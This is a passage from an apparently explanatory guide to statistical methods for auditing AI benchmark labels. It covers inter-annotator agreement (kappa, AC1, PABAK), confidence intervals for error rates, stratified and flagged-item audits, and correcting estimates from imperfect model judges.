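Kappa can be negative even when a majority of annotators accepts every pair. In a hypothetical audit of 100 pairs from a good dataset, all three annotators accept 90 pairs and split 2–1 in favour of "relevant" on the other 10. Observed agreement is (90 + 10 × 1/3) ÷ 100, or 93%. But 290 of the 300 labels are "relevant", so chance agreement is 0.967² + 0.033², or 93.6%. The annotators agree slightly less often than chance predicts, so kappa is −0.03.

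Statisticians call this the *prevalence paradox* because it arises when one category is very common. A kappa near zero is still a fair summary of this sample. The sample has only ten "not relevant" labels, and no two of them fall on the same pair. Ten such labels placed at random among the 300 would also land on ten different pairs about 73% of the time. The sample therefore provides no evidence that the annotators can recognise a bad pair.

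When labels are lopsided, kappa depends on a few of them and can still be high. If nine of the ten rejections had fallen on three pairs that everyone rejected, and the tenth on another pair, kappa would be 0.90 with the same label frequencies.

Kappa is undefined when annotators give every item the same label, because observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens when three people accept all 100 pairs in an audit, even though that is the best possible result for the dataset's builder.

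Kappa can be undefined or negative even when annotators mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracted legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, and two tax-law experts scored the results from 1 to 5. Both experts gave the model's account of the outcome a 5 for all 28 issues they both scored, so kappa was undefined. For the form of the summaries, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. The published averages imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4 and the other gave a 4 to two different summaries.

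A few items can change kappa greatly. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026), two raters judged AI models for satellite images and similar data. They agreed on 13 of 14 models when judging whether a model came with benchmarks that others could replicate, but Cohen's kappa was 0.00. One rater had given all 14 models the same answer, which always makes Cohen's kappa zero because the agreement expected by chance then equals the agreement observed. The published figures imply that the raters also agreed on 13 of 14 models when judging whether the provider guaranteed a stable service, but there kappa was 0.63 because both had given the rarer answer to the same model.

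The clearest comparison comes from a study of complaints about AI on Reddit. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, had a language model pick out posts that described harm from AI and summarise each one. Two researchers checked samples of 100:

| What the researchers judged | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the post was about harm from AI | 90% | 0.78 |
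| Whether the harm in the summary was really in the post | 92% | 0.29 |
| Whether the summary included the post's main harm | 93% | 0.19 |

Kappa was highest for the first check, where the researchers agreed least. For that check, the team drew 50 posts that the model accepted and 50 that it rejected, so both labels were common. Only about a tenth of the posts in the full collection passed the filter, so a simple random sample would probably have given a different kappa. For the other two checks, nearly all the summaries were good.

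To see how much prevalence can do on its own, suppose that each annotator is right 90% of the time on every kind of item and that their mistakes are independent. Any two of them then agree on 82% of items, whatever the mix. Kappa depends on the mix:

| Share of items truly relevant | Observed agreement | Fleiss's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
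| 90% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 82% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

In a relevance audit, a cleaner dataset has a higher share of relevant items, so equally careful annotators will produce a lower kappa for it. The kappa of 0.10 for broad topics in Diddee and colleagues' study is probably an example of this.

However, the fall in kappa does reflect a drop in the reliability of the "not relevant" labels. When 95% of the items are relevant, one of these annotators wrongly rejects 95 good items in every 1,000 and rightly rejects 45 bad ones. Only about a third of the "not relevant" labels are then correct, compared with 90% when the classes are equal. The low kappa therefore matters to an auditor who plans to delete whatever an annotator rejects.

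### The case for AC1 and PABAK, and against them

The last two columns of the table show the usual remedies. *PABAK* (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) assumes that annotators who guessed would use both labels equally often, so chance agreement is always 0.5 and the coefficient is twice the observed agreement, minus 1. James describes the same quantity under an older name, *S*, which dates from 1954 and allows for any number of labels.

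The statistician Kilem Gwet introduced *AC1* in 2001, with a different estimate of chance agreement from kappa's. He assumed that people guess only on items they find hard, and that lopsided labels are a sign that most items were easy. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at twice the product of their shares, which is chance *disagreement* in kappa. For the audit of 100 pairs, this is 0.064, so AC1 is (0.933 − 0.064) ÷ (1 − 0.064), or 0.93. PABAK for the same audit is 0.87.

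| Example | Observed agreement | Fleiss's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items, mostly relevant | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Ten items, nearly balanced | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 100 items, nearly all relevant | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

These coefficients are appealing when annotators almost always agree but kappa is as low as if they were guessing. AC1 was 0.91 and 0.92 on the two summary checks by Rowe and colleagues, and 0.92 on the replicable benchmarks that Young and colleagues looked for. Both teams argue that AC1 describes their annotators more accurately than kappa does.

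This is only partly right for the summaries. The votes on whether the harm in a summary was really in the post can be reconstructed from the figures that Rowe and colleagues published. One researcher rejected 5 summaries and the other rejected 7, but they agreed on only 2 of those rejections. Both accepted 90, so a reader can trust that most summaries are sound. But they disagreed on 8 of the 10 summaries that at least one of them rejected. AC1 reflects the broad agreement that most summaries are sound, and kappa reflects the disagreement about which ones are wrong.

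AC1 also doesn't distinguish careful reading from no reading. Suppose three annotators click "relevant" 29 times out of 30 without looking at the pairs. They agree about 93.6% of the time, and their AC1 is about 0.93, the same as the careful team's. Kappa doesn't separate the two teams either, since it is close to zero for both. An auditor can distinguish them only by mixing in decoys and counting how many each team rejects.

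PABAK only rescales observed agreement, so it adds no information. Because it assumes that guessers use all labels equally often, its value also depends on how many labels the form offers. With two labels and 80% agreement, *S* is 0.60. If the form offers two extra labels that nobody picks, *S* rises to 0.73 although no annotator has changed a vote.

James has milder reservations about AC1, because fewer papers report it and its value depends on the analyst's choices. One such choice is how to weight grades in *AC2*, the version of AC1 for ordered grades. Piccioli and colleagues used quadratic weights, so a difference of one point on their five-point scale counts as 94% agreement. When the experts scored how well the model had chosen the level of generality for each legal issue, they gave the same score only 64.3% of the time. For this quality, AC2 was 0.93 and the quadratically weighted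 kappa was 0.48. AC2 was at least 0.93 for all nine qualities they scored, so it barely distinguished the quality on which the experts differed most from the one on which they always agreed.

PABAK and AC1 mostly follow the raw agreement, so they are useful when the question is how often two annotators would give the same answer on this mix of items. Kappa is better for judging whether the annotators can tell the two categories apart, but it needs a sample with enough items from each.

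Reporting agreement separately for each label is often more helpful. In the summary check, when one researcher accepted a summary, the other also accepted it 96% of the time, but when one rejected a summary, the other also rejected it only 33% of the time. For the invented audit of 100 pairs, the figures are 97% and 0%. Builders can let readers calculate all of these by publishing how many items had each pattern of votes. With three annotators and two labels, this takes only four numbers.

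### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Papers usually describe kappa values in words, using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values below 0 are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The cut-offs were the opinion of Landis and Koch, who offered no evidence for them and applied them to an example with two annotators.

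Other authors chose different limits. Fleiss later proposed calling values above 0.75 excellent, those from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good and those below 0.40 poor. In content analysis, Krippendorff's field, researchers commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. The ten-item audit, with a kappa of 0.44 and an alpha of 0.46, is "moderate" on the earlier scale, "fair to good" on Fleiss's and unusable by the content analysis standard.

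No set of limits would work everywhere, because kappa depends on much more than the annotators' skill. Annotators who are right 90% of the time have a "substantial" kappa if half the items are relevant and a "slight" one if 99% are. The kappa for the 100 graded pairs above is "moderate" without weights and "substantial" with them. James cites a review of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report kappa-type coefficients without considering the balance of labels, the sample size or the annotators' expertise.

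The level of agreement a dataset needs also depends on what its labels are for. Moderate agreement can be enough for ranking search engines, as Voorhees found, but a dataset whose users will inspect individual errors needs higher agreement. James mentions a proposal to drop universal cut-offs and compare each kappa with the agreement reached when other people repeat the same task. This would account for the task's difficulty, but it requires a second round of labelling that few builders pay for.

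### Why agreement is not accuracy

If every item has one right answer, the kappa of 0.44 in the ten-item example is compatible with anywhere from 10% to 90% of the labels being wrong. Each of the three split items has at least one wrong label, so at least 3 of the 30 labels are wrong. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, so as many as 27 could be wrong: all 21 labels on the seven unanimous items and the two majority labels on each split item.

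Annotators can make the same mistake because they share a misunderstanding. Suppose a benchmark is supposed to test whether a page answers a question, but the instructions tell annotators to accept a page if it is "about" the question. For a question about how to reset a router, all three accept a shop page that sells routers. They may do this consistently across the whole sample and reach a very high kappa, even though the benchmark contains many pages that don't answer the questions. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement in this way, and that tight deadlines can too if people make superficial judgments.

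Two auditors of BigVul who share a definition of a vulnerable function may agree closely, but their kappa doesn't measure whether that definition is right.

Annotator errors and ambiguous items both lower kappa, so an auditor has to read the disputed items to find out why a value is low.

Kappa is also inflated if annotators discuss their labels before agreement is measured. If the three annotators in the ten-item example discuss the split items and all adopt the majority label, kappa rises from 0.44 to 1. Rowe and colleagues and Young and colleagues both calculated agreement before resolving disagreements, so their figures describe independent judgments.

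Training annotators on separate material is a smaller problem. In the study by Piccioli and colleagues, the two experts wrote their guidelines together, using 20 judgments that were not in the test, and then worked separately. Their agreement on the test judgments is genuine, but they had already talked through the hard cases. A third expert with only the written guidelines might well agree with them less.

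### One annotator's label and the majority's

Kappa estimates how consistent single annotators are with one another. Many datasets use the majority label of three people, which is usually more reliable than one person's label. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant items, the kappa between two single annotators is 0.64, and the kappa between the majority labels of two separate teams of three is 0.89. With 95% relevant items, these kappas are 0.25 and 0.61.

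Real gains are smaller because errors cluster on ambiguous items, where a majority vote may depend on which three people labeled the item. If all three misread the guidelines in the same way, voting doesn't correct the error.

Readers therefore need to know who labelled the rest of the data. In the geospatial study, both raters scored 20 models and then divided the remaining 69 between them, so most of the published ratings are one person's judgment and the single-annotator figure is the right one to use. A benchmark with three votes on every item deserves more trust than its kappa suggests. If the builders audited only a sample, the kappa applies only to the audit, not to the rest of the labels.

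### How precise is a published kappa?

A kappa from a sample is an estimate and needs a confidence interval. For the ten-item example, the standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.94, which overlaps every band on the Landis and Koch scale. The approximation is crude for so few items, but it is safe to conclude that we learn almost nothing from ten items. With 100 items in the same proportions, the interval is 0.28 to 0.60, and with 1,000 it is 0.39 to 0.49. James recommends giving an interval with every agreement coefficient. A p-value is a poor substitute because it shows only whether the annotators agreed more than expected by chance, and in a large sample even a kappa of 0.1 can be statistically significant.

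Analysts often calculate the interval with a *bootstrap*. A program draws items from the sample at random, with replacement, to build a new sample of the same size, then calculates kappa for it. The program repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several items come from the same source, the program should draw whole sources. Piccioli and colleagues did this for their precision and recall scores, resampling entire court judgments 10,000 times because the issues within one judgment are related.

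Even a bootstrap fails when one label is very rare. In the geospatial study, the raters disagreed about replicable benchmarks for only one of the 14 models. About 35% of bootstrap samples would miss that model, and in those samples every rating is the same, so kappa is undefined.

Many papers report kappa without a confidence interval or the observed agreement. For *LaoBench*, a test of AI models in the Lao language, Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) had three annotators independently choose the correct answers to 500 sampled questions, but reported only a Fleiss's kappa of 0.87. We can estimate the missing figures. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so if the annotators' answers were spread evenly over them, chance agreement was 25%. Observed agreement was then about 0.25 + 0.87 × 0.75, or 90%. If every disagreement was 2–1, about 73 of the 500 questions had a dissenter, and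 the confidence interval for kappa is roughly 0.84 to 0.90.

Sampling error is therefore a minor concern for this figure. A more important limit is that it measures how well the annotators agree with one another, not with the answer key. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence about the key from a separate test. Three Lao experts answered the multiple-choice questions without outside help and matched the key more than 97% of the time in every subject area.

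## How is a dataset's error rate estimated from a checked sample?

Suppose the builder of the 10,000 question-and-page pairs draws 100 at random, and careful annotators find that 19 have a wrong label. The best single estimate of the error rate is 19%, but another random 100 might easily contain 15 or 24 wrong labels. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges include the true rate for about 95% of samples.

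The *Wilson interval* is a good choice for error rates. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. For an observed rate *p* among *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 19 of 100 checked labels are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for the dataset's error rate is 12.5% to 27.8%. If 76 of 400 are wrong, which is also 19%, the interval is 15.5% to 23.1%.

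Many papers use the simpler formula *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works badly when errors are rare. If the annotators find no errors in 100 pairs, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the whole dataset is free of errors. The Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%, so as many as 370 of the 10,000 labels could be wrong.

The same calculation works for the audits in earlier sections. Wei and colleagues' experts accepted 96.7% of 150 query-and-paper pairs, so the interval for the share of bad pairs is 1.4% to 7.6%.

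The width of the interval depends on how many items people check and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. A sample of 400 gives almost the same width for a million pairs as for 10,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks. To get the 19% estimate to within one percentage point, the builder would have to check about 3,700 of the 10,000 pairs. If three annotators each spend three minutes on a pair, that is about 555 hours of work.

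These formulas assume that the auditor draws each pair separately. If the auditor picks 20 websites and checks 20 pairs from each, the pairs from a site that has shut down will all fail, and the 400 checks will give a less precise estimate than 400 separate draws would. The auditor can account for this by bootstrapping over whole sources, as Piccioli and colleagues did for their court judgments.

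### Sampling some groups more heavily

A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of the benchmark's 1,000 pairs on current events, too few to show whether that subject is much worse than the rest. The builder can take a *stratified* sample instead, which means dividing the dataset into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. For example:

| Group | Pairs in the dataset | Pairs checked | Wrong | Pairs that each checked pair stands for |
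|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current events | 1,000 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 5 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 45 |

In the sample, 140 of 400 labels are wrong, or 35%. This overstates the dataset's error rate because half the sample came from a tenth of the data, where errors are more common. To correct for this, the builder weights each wrong label by the number of pairs it represents, which is 5 for the 110 wrong labels from that tenth and 45 for the 30 from the rest. The estimate is 110 × 5 + 30 × 45 = 1,900 wrong labels in 10,000 pairs, or 19%.

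Checking equal numbers of pairs from groups of unequal size raises the margin of error for the whole dataset to about 4.5 points, compared with 3.8 for a simple random sample of 400, but lowers the margin for current events from about 15 points to 7. Drawing 40 and 360 pairs, in proportion to the groups' sizes, would give the smallest overall margin of the three methods (3.7 points) but a large one for current events.

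MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, shows why the groups matter. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions, an average of 100 per subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. If they checked 100 virology questions, the interval for that subject is about 47% to 66%, which is wide, but even at its lower end nearly half the questions contain errors.

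Auditors can also group items by how suspicious they look. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) describes a Turkish benchmark whose builder added borrowed answer options to the questions. Some of those options might also be correct. The audit covered 101 flagged and 99 unflagged questions, with weights fixed before labelling. One annotator found 47 questions with more than one right answer. The other found 31 and left 25 unresolved. Without the weights, 47 out of 200 is not a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark, since flagged questions make up about half of the sample whatever their share of the dataset.

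### Audits of flagged items give a minimum

If 1% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains about four errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't help a builder who wants to repair the dataset. Many auditors therefore use a program to flag suspicious items and ask people to check only those.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in MMLU's answer key in a preprint of 1 December 2026, which EconoTimes described in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.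 Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had picked.

At least 63 of the 5,406 keys are wrong, or 1.2%. This is a minimum because nobody in this study reviewed the questions on which any model's answer matched the key. The 91% of flags that proved correct measures how well the flags work, not MMLU's error rate.

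The gap between the true rate and the minimum depends on *recall*, the share of all wrong labels that the flags catch. Gema and colleagues had already corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions. The 12 models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 original keys, a recall of 40%. If the flags catch 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. Allowing for chance in the recall figure, the total is between about 125 and 210. Even this is probably too low, because models are also likely to flag the errors that human reviewers notice, so recall on the errors nobody has found yet would be below 40%.

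An auditor can get a better estimate by also checking some items that raised no flag. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 12 models on medical questions, an AI model reviewed the answer keys of a set of questions, including 107 that all 12 models had missed and a random 60 that all 12 had solved. The reviewer was not shown which group a question came from or how any model had answered it. It questioned 65 of the 107 keys and none of the 60, which is good evidence that wrong keys are concentrated among the missed questions. But the Wilson interval for zero errors in a sample of 60 still extends to 6%. If there are thousands of solved questions, 6% of them would be more than the 65 keys questioned among the missed ones.

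### How programs raise flags

*Confident learning*, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, compares each label with the predictions of a classifier that did not train on that item. In a dataset of photographs labelled "husky" and "wolf", the program first calculates the average probability of "wolf" that the classifier gives to photographs labelled "wolf". If that average is 0.80 and a photograph labelled "husky" gets 0.90 for "wolf", the program flags it as a probable wolf. Each class has its own threshold, so the program can still flag probable members of a class to which the classifier usually gives low probabilities. The method needs items from every class, so it can't run on a benchmark like the invented one, in which every pair has the label "relevant".

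Flagging labels to which classifiers give low probability can find many errors and still miss most of them. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the official label. A separate team had relabelled all the images by hand and found 11.1% of the official labels wrong. Among the lowest-ranked 3.8% of images, 58% of the labels were wrong, about five times the overall rate, but those images contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

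Other methods need only a record of which models answered which items correctly, not the models' probabilities. They are based on *item response models*, which designers of school tests use to describe how the chance of answering a question correctly rises with a person's ability. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that do well overall should do better than weak models on every item. If the three strongest of five models fail an item and the two weakest pass it, the item correlates negatively with the total score, and a wrong answer key is one likely reason.

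Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea in an audit that combines that correlation with two measures of whether models that get one item right also tend to get the others right. The Stanford AI Lab tested the approach on nine benchmarks, with experts reviewing the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 84% of the reviewed items were invalid.

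In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, human annotators had already marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Many of these were among each measure's top flags, but few appeared further down. The measures flagged different invalid questions, so none flagged them all. The assumption that a benchmark tests a single ability can also fail. A benchmark that mixes chemistry with Thai social customs may contain valid questions on which strong models do worse than weak ones.

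A Thai-speaking expert who checked questions flagged by the Stanford team found answer keys that were wrong for reasons few models could have explained. In scanned Thai exams, for example, software had misread the numeral for seven as the similar-looking one for three. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, but for about 28 of those the fault was in the grading program rather than the label. The program could reject "$4.00" because the key was "4".

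Agreement among models, the signal that Yue and Vance used, is the easiest to collect because it needs only the models' answers. It can mislead, though, because models make the same mistakes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question in three medical question sets. The eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. The key may be wrong in some of these cases, but an auditor who changed it in all of them would surely add errors.

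Evidence from outside the models helps distinguish wrong unanimous answers from right ones. When the researchers showed the models retrieved documents that contradicted the unanimous answer, the majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. Merely instructing the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) calls the questions it flags candidates, not errors. On MMStar, a test of how well models understand images, all of the models' usable answers contradicted the answer key on 134 of 1,500 questions, or 8.9%. The paper gives a Wilson interval of 7.6% to 10.5% for the share of flagged questions. The share of wrong keys could be lower or higher.

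The newest kind of flag comes from AI agents that inspect a benchmark's files and write a report on each task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran such an agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found a major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics, where an answer is often a number, and 42.2% for safety benchmarks. The 25.7% is not a rate of wrong labels, because major issues also include missing software and instructions that leave out something the grader checks for.

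Reviewers checked 56 of the major issues and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. Multiplying the 25.7% of tasks flagged with a major issue by 73% suggests that about 19% of tasks have a flaw that reviewers would confirm. However, all 56 issues came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so they may not be typical.

Wang and colleagues could estimate recall only where someone else had already listed the errors. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, had proposed repairs for 21 issues, and the agent independently found 14 of them. If it finds two thirds of the issues everywhere, the 19% would rise to about 28%, and the misses and false alarms would roughly cancel. That assumption is very uncertain, since the recall figure rests on 21 issues in one benchmark, where the agent could also read records of past runs. When Wang and colleagues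 audited the same tasks with and without such records, the audit without them flagged only about half of the major issues found with them.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge can check all 10,000 pairs, which removes the luck of the sample but adds the judge's own mistakes. Some of its flags are on correct labels, and it overlooks some wrong ones. If people have measured both kinds of mistake, the formula that Lee and colleagues apply to the share of items a judge passes can also recover the true error rate from the share it flags. Rogan and Gladen devised it for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. The flags come from wrong labels that the judge catches and right labels that it wrongly flags:

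flagged share = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 16% of the pairs overall, including two thirds of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. The true error rate is then (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.667 − 0.05), or 17.8%. About 1,784 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and the judge flags 1,189 of them. It also flags 411 of the 8,216 correct labels, for a total of 1,600 flagged pairs.

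The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration items as on the rest of the data. It also divides by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate, a standard measure of a test's quality according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If the judge flags wrong labels only slightly more often than right ones, the divisor is close to zero, and a small error in either rate produces a large error in the result.

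The formula can give a negative estimate when the judge flags fewer items than expected from its false-alarm rate alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, and it sets negative estimates to zero. It computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole papers. The bootstrap also randomly varies the judge's measured error rates, which are uncertain because they come from only 164 hand-labelled pairs.

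The formula doesn't work for a judge that never raises a flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A 0% rate from such a judge doesn't show that failures are rare, and no calculation can turn it into an estimate of the true rate.

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine a few human labels with many from an automatic judge. It starts from the error rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it by comparing how often the judge flags pairs in the sample and in the whole dataset. Suppose people find 40 wrong labels among 200 random pairs, or 20%. The judge flags 18% of those pairs but only 16% of the full 10,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad pairs. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the estimate by whatever fraction of this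 two-point gap makes the result most precise. For this judge the fraction is about two thirds, so the estimate is 18.7%.

The choice of method matters more than one might expect. Here are approximate 95% margins for the same judge and 200 random hand-checked pairs, if the true error rate is 17.8%:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, ignoring the judge | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±6.3 points |
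| PPI++ | ±4.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than one based on the 200 human labels alone, because the formula uses them only to measure the judge's mistakes, not to estimate the error rate directly. PPI++ uses them for both, which improves precision as much as checking about 70% more pairs by hand.

The Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage when the human labels come from outside the dataset being audited. The calibration sample can contain a different share of wrong labels from the dataset, and an auditor can use one calibration sample for several datasets. Both uses require the judge's error rates to be the same on the calibration sample and on each dataset, which is often not the case.

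### Two audits that show the correction working and failing

Guo's November 2026 study includes such a failure. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard are collections of difficult images built with failure screens. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, for which human relabelings exist. The rest is mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs of household objects in odd positions. Nobody had independently relabelled these sources or ImageNet-A.

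Guo had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check random samples of images from both sources, and counted an image as mislabelled only if both models flagged it. One volunteer then labelled 200 images from each source without seeing the models' results.

| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard's other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Called mislabelled by both judges | 4.0% of 600 | 30.5% of 275 |
| Judges' figure, corrected with their error rates on ImageNet | 0–3% | 32–72% |
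| Wrong according to the volunteer, among images the volunteer could decide | 10% of 140 (interval 5–16%) | 41% of 143 (33–48%) |
| Volunteer's figure, corrected for misses | 14% (7–25%) | 57% (40–90%) |
| Judges' figure, corrected with their error rates against the volunteer | 43% (16–70%) | 39% (30–49%) |

The judges caught 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet images of the kind that failure screens select, but on ImageNet-A they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer found. Correcting their 4.0% estimate with the ImageNet rates therefore lowered it to between 0% and 3%, when it should have risen. An earlier analysis by the team that relabelled ImageNet put the minimum error rate for ImageNet-A at 5.8%.

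Using the judges' error rates on ImageNet-A gives 43%, which is no better. The judges caught one of 14 wrong labels, a recall of 7.1%, and their false-alarm rate was about 1.6%, so the formula's divisor is only 0.056. The formula would have given 19% if they had caught one more wrong label, and a negative number if they had caught none. Guo rightly uses the volunteer's 10% instead.

For ImageNet-Hard's other sources, the judges agreed well enough with the volunteer for the formula to work. They caught 65% of the wrong labels, and the corrected figure of 39% is close to the volunteer's 41%. Guo later had the judges check all 5,090 images from these sources, and both called 35.6% mislabelled. This narrowed the interval around the judges' raw figure from 11 points to less than 3, but the estimate corrected with the ImageNet rates still ranged from 42% to 87%, because checking more images can't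 remove uncertainty about how accurate the judges are.

To measure the volunteer's own mistakes, Guo mixed in 30 ImageNet images on which both earlier relabelings agreed, half with right labels and half with wrong ones. The volunteer rejected none of the right labels but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they could decide on. If the volunteer also misses 29% of wrong labels elsewhere, the measured 41% is 71% of the true error rate, which is then 0.41 ÷ 0.71, or about 57%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with the volunteer in place of the judge and a false-alarm rate of zero. The interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because the correction depends on only 14 images.

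The human figures are less certain than their intervals suggest, for two other reasons. First, the volunteer marked more than a quarter of the images unclear. ImageNet-A's error rate is 7% if all the labels on its unclear images are right and 37% if all are wrong. For ImageNet-Hard's other sources, the range is 29% to 57%. Second, ObjectNet's labels record which object the photographer placed in the scene, so some labels the volunteer rejected may be correct but impossible to confirm from the picture. The volunteer rejected 66% of the ObjectNet labels and 34% of the labels on sketches.

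### More items or more annotators?

An auditor with money for 1,200 labels can have one person check each of 1,200 items, or three people check each of 400. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, if the budget is large enough, one label per item on as many items as possible gives the best chance of identifying which of two classifiers is more accurate at a yes-or-no task. Most builders assume that several labels per item are better, which is wasteful for this common purpose.

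Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time and one classifier is five points more accurate than the other. With single labels, wrong labels reduce the expected gap in scores to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 times the true gap, or 3 points. A majority vote of three such annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected gap to about 4 points, 1.32 times as large. But for the same number of labels, voting leaves a third as many items, which makes the random error in the measured gap about 1.73 times as large (the square root of three). The random error grows more than the gap at any annotator accuracy above chance, because three votes can never increase the gap by more than a factor of 1.5.

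This argument with averages only sketches the proof, which holds for large budgets. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of smaller budgets, accuracies and gaps by computer and found no exception. The theorem can fail if the wrong labels systematically favour the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels mainly where that helps the better one, or if collecting new items takes a lot of work. The last condition matters for benchmarks such as BOXBOX, in which each task took more than nine hours to curate, but it's a minor problem for crawled question-and-page pairs.

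Google researchers seem to recommend the opposite. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few for subjective tasks, and that more than ten are often necessary. Their advice comes from simulations in Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), *Forest vs Tree*, which used five labelled datasets on questions such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot conversation is safe. The simulations generated answers for two models, one that matched the spread of human opinion and one that deviated from it. They then tested how reliably different numbers of items and annotators per item revealed the difference, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 annotators per item. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models revealed the difference reliably with no more than 1,000 labels in total, nearly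 always with more than ten per item.

The two findings mostly concern different goals. Korn and Welty agree that more items are generally better when the score is the share of items on which a model matches the majority. They want more annotators when the benchmark is meant to capture how opinion divides. If 60% of people consider one comment toxic and 90% another, both comments get the same majority label, and a benchmark that stores only that label can't distinguish a model that predicts the difference from one that doesn't. Small groups are also unreliable on the first comment, since three random annotators would produce a "not toxic" majority about 35% of the time.

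Estimating an error rate is a third goal, and Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't cover it. They need only the order of two classifiers, which survives a good deal of label noise, while an audit has to get the number itself right. Suppose 19% of the labels are wrong and each annotator is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes:

| Use of 1,200 labels | Expected share judged wrong | Margin of error |
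|---|---|---|
| One annotator on each of 1,200 items | 25.2% | ±2.5 points |
| Majority of three on each of 400 items | 20.7% | ±4.0 points |

The single-label audit gives an interval of about 23% to 28%, which excludes the true error rate of 19%. The dataset has many more right labels than wrong ones, so right labels mistakenly marked as wrong push the estimate up. The three-person audit gives a wider interval that includes the true rate.

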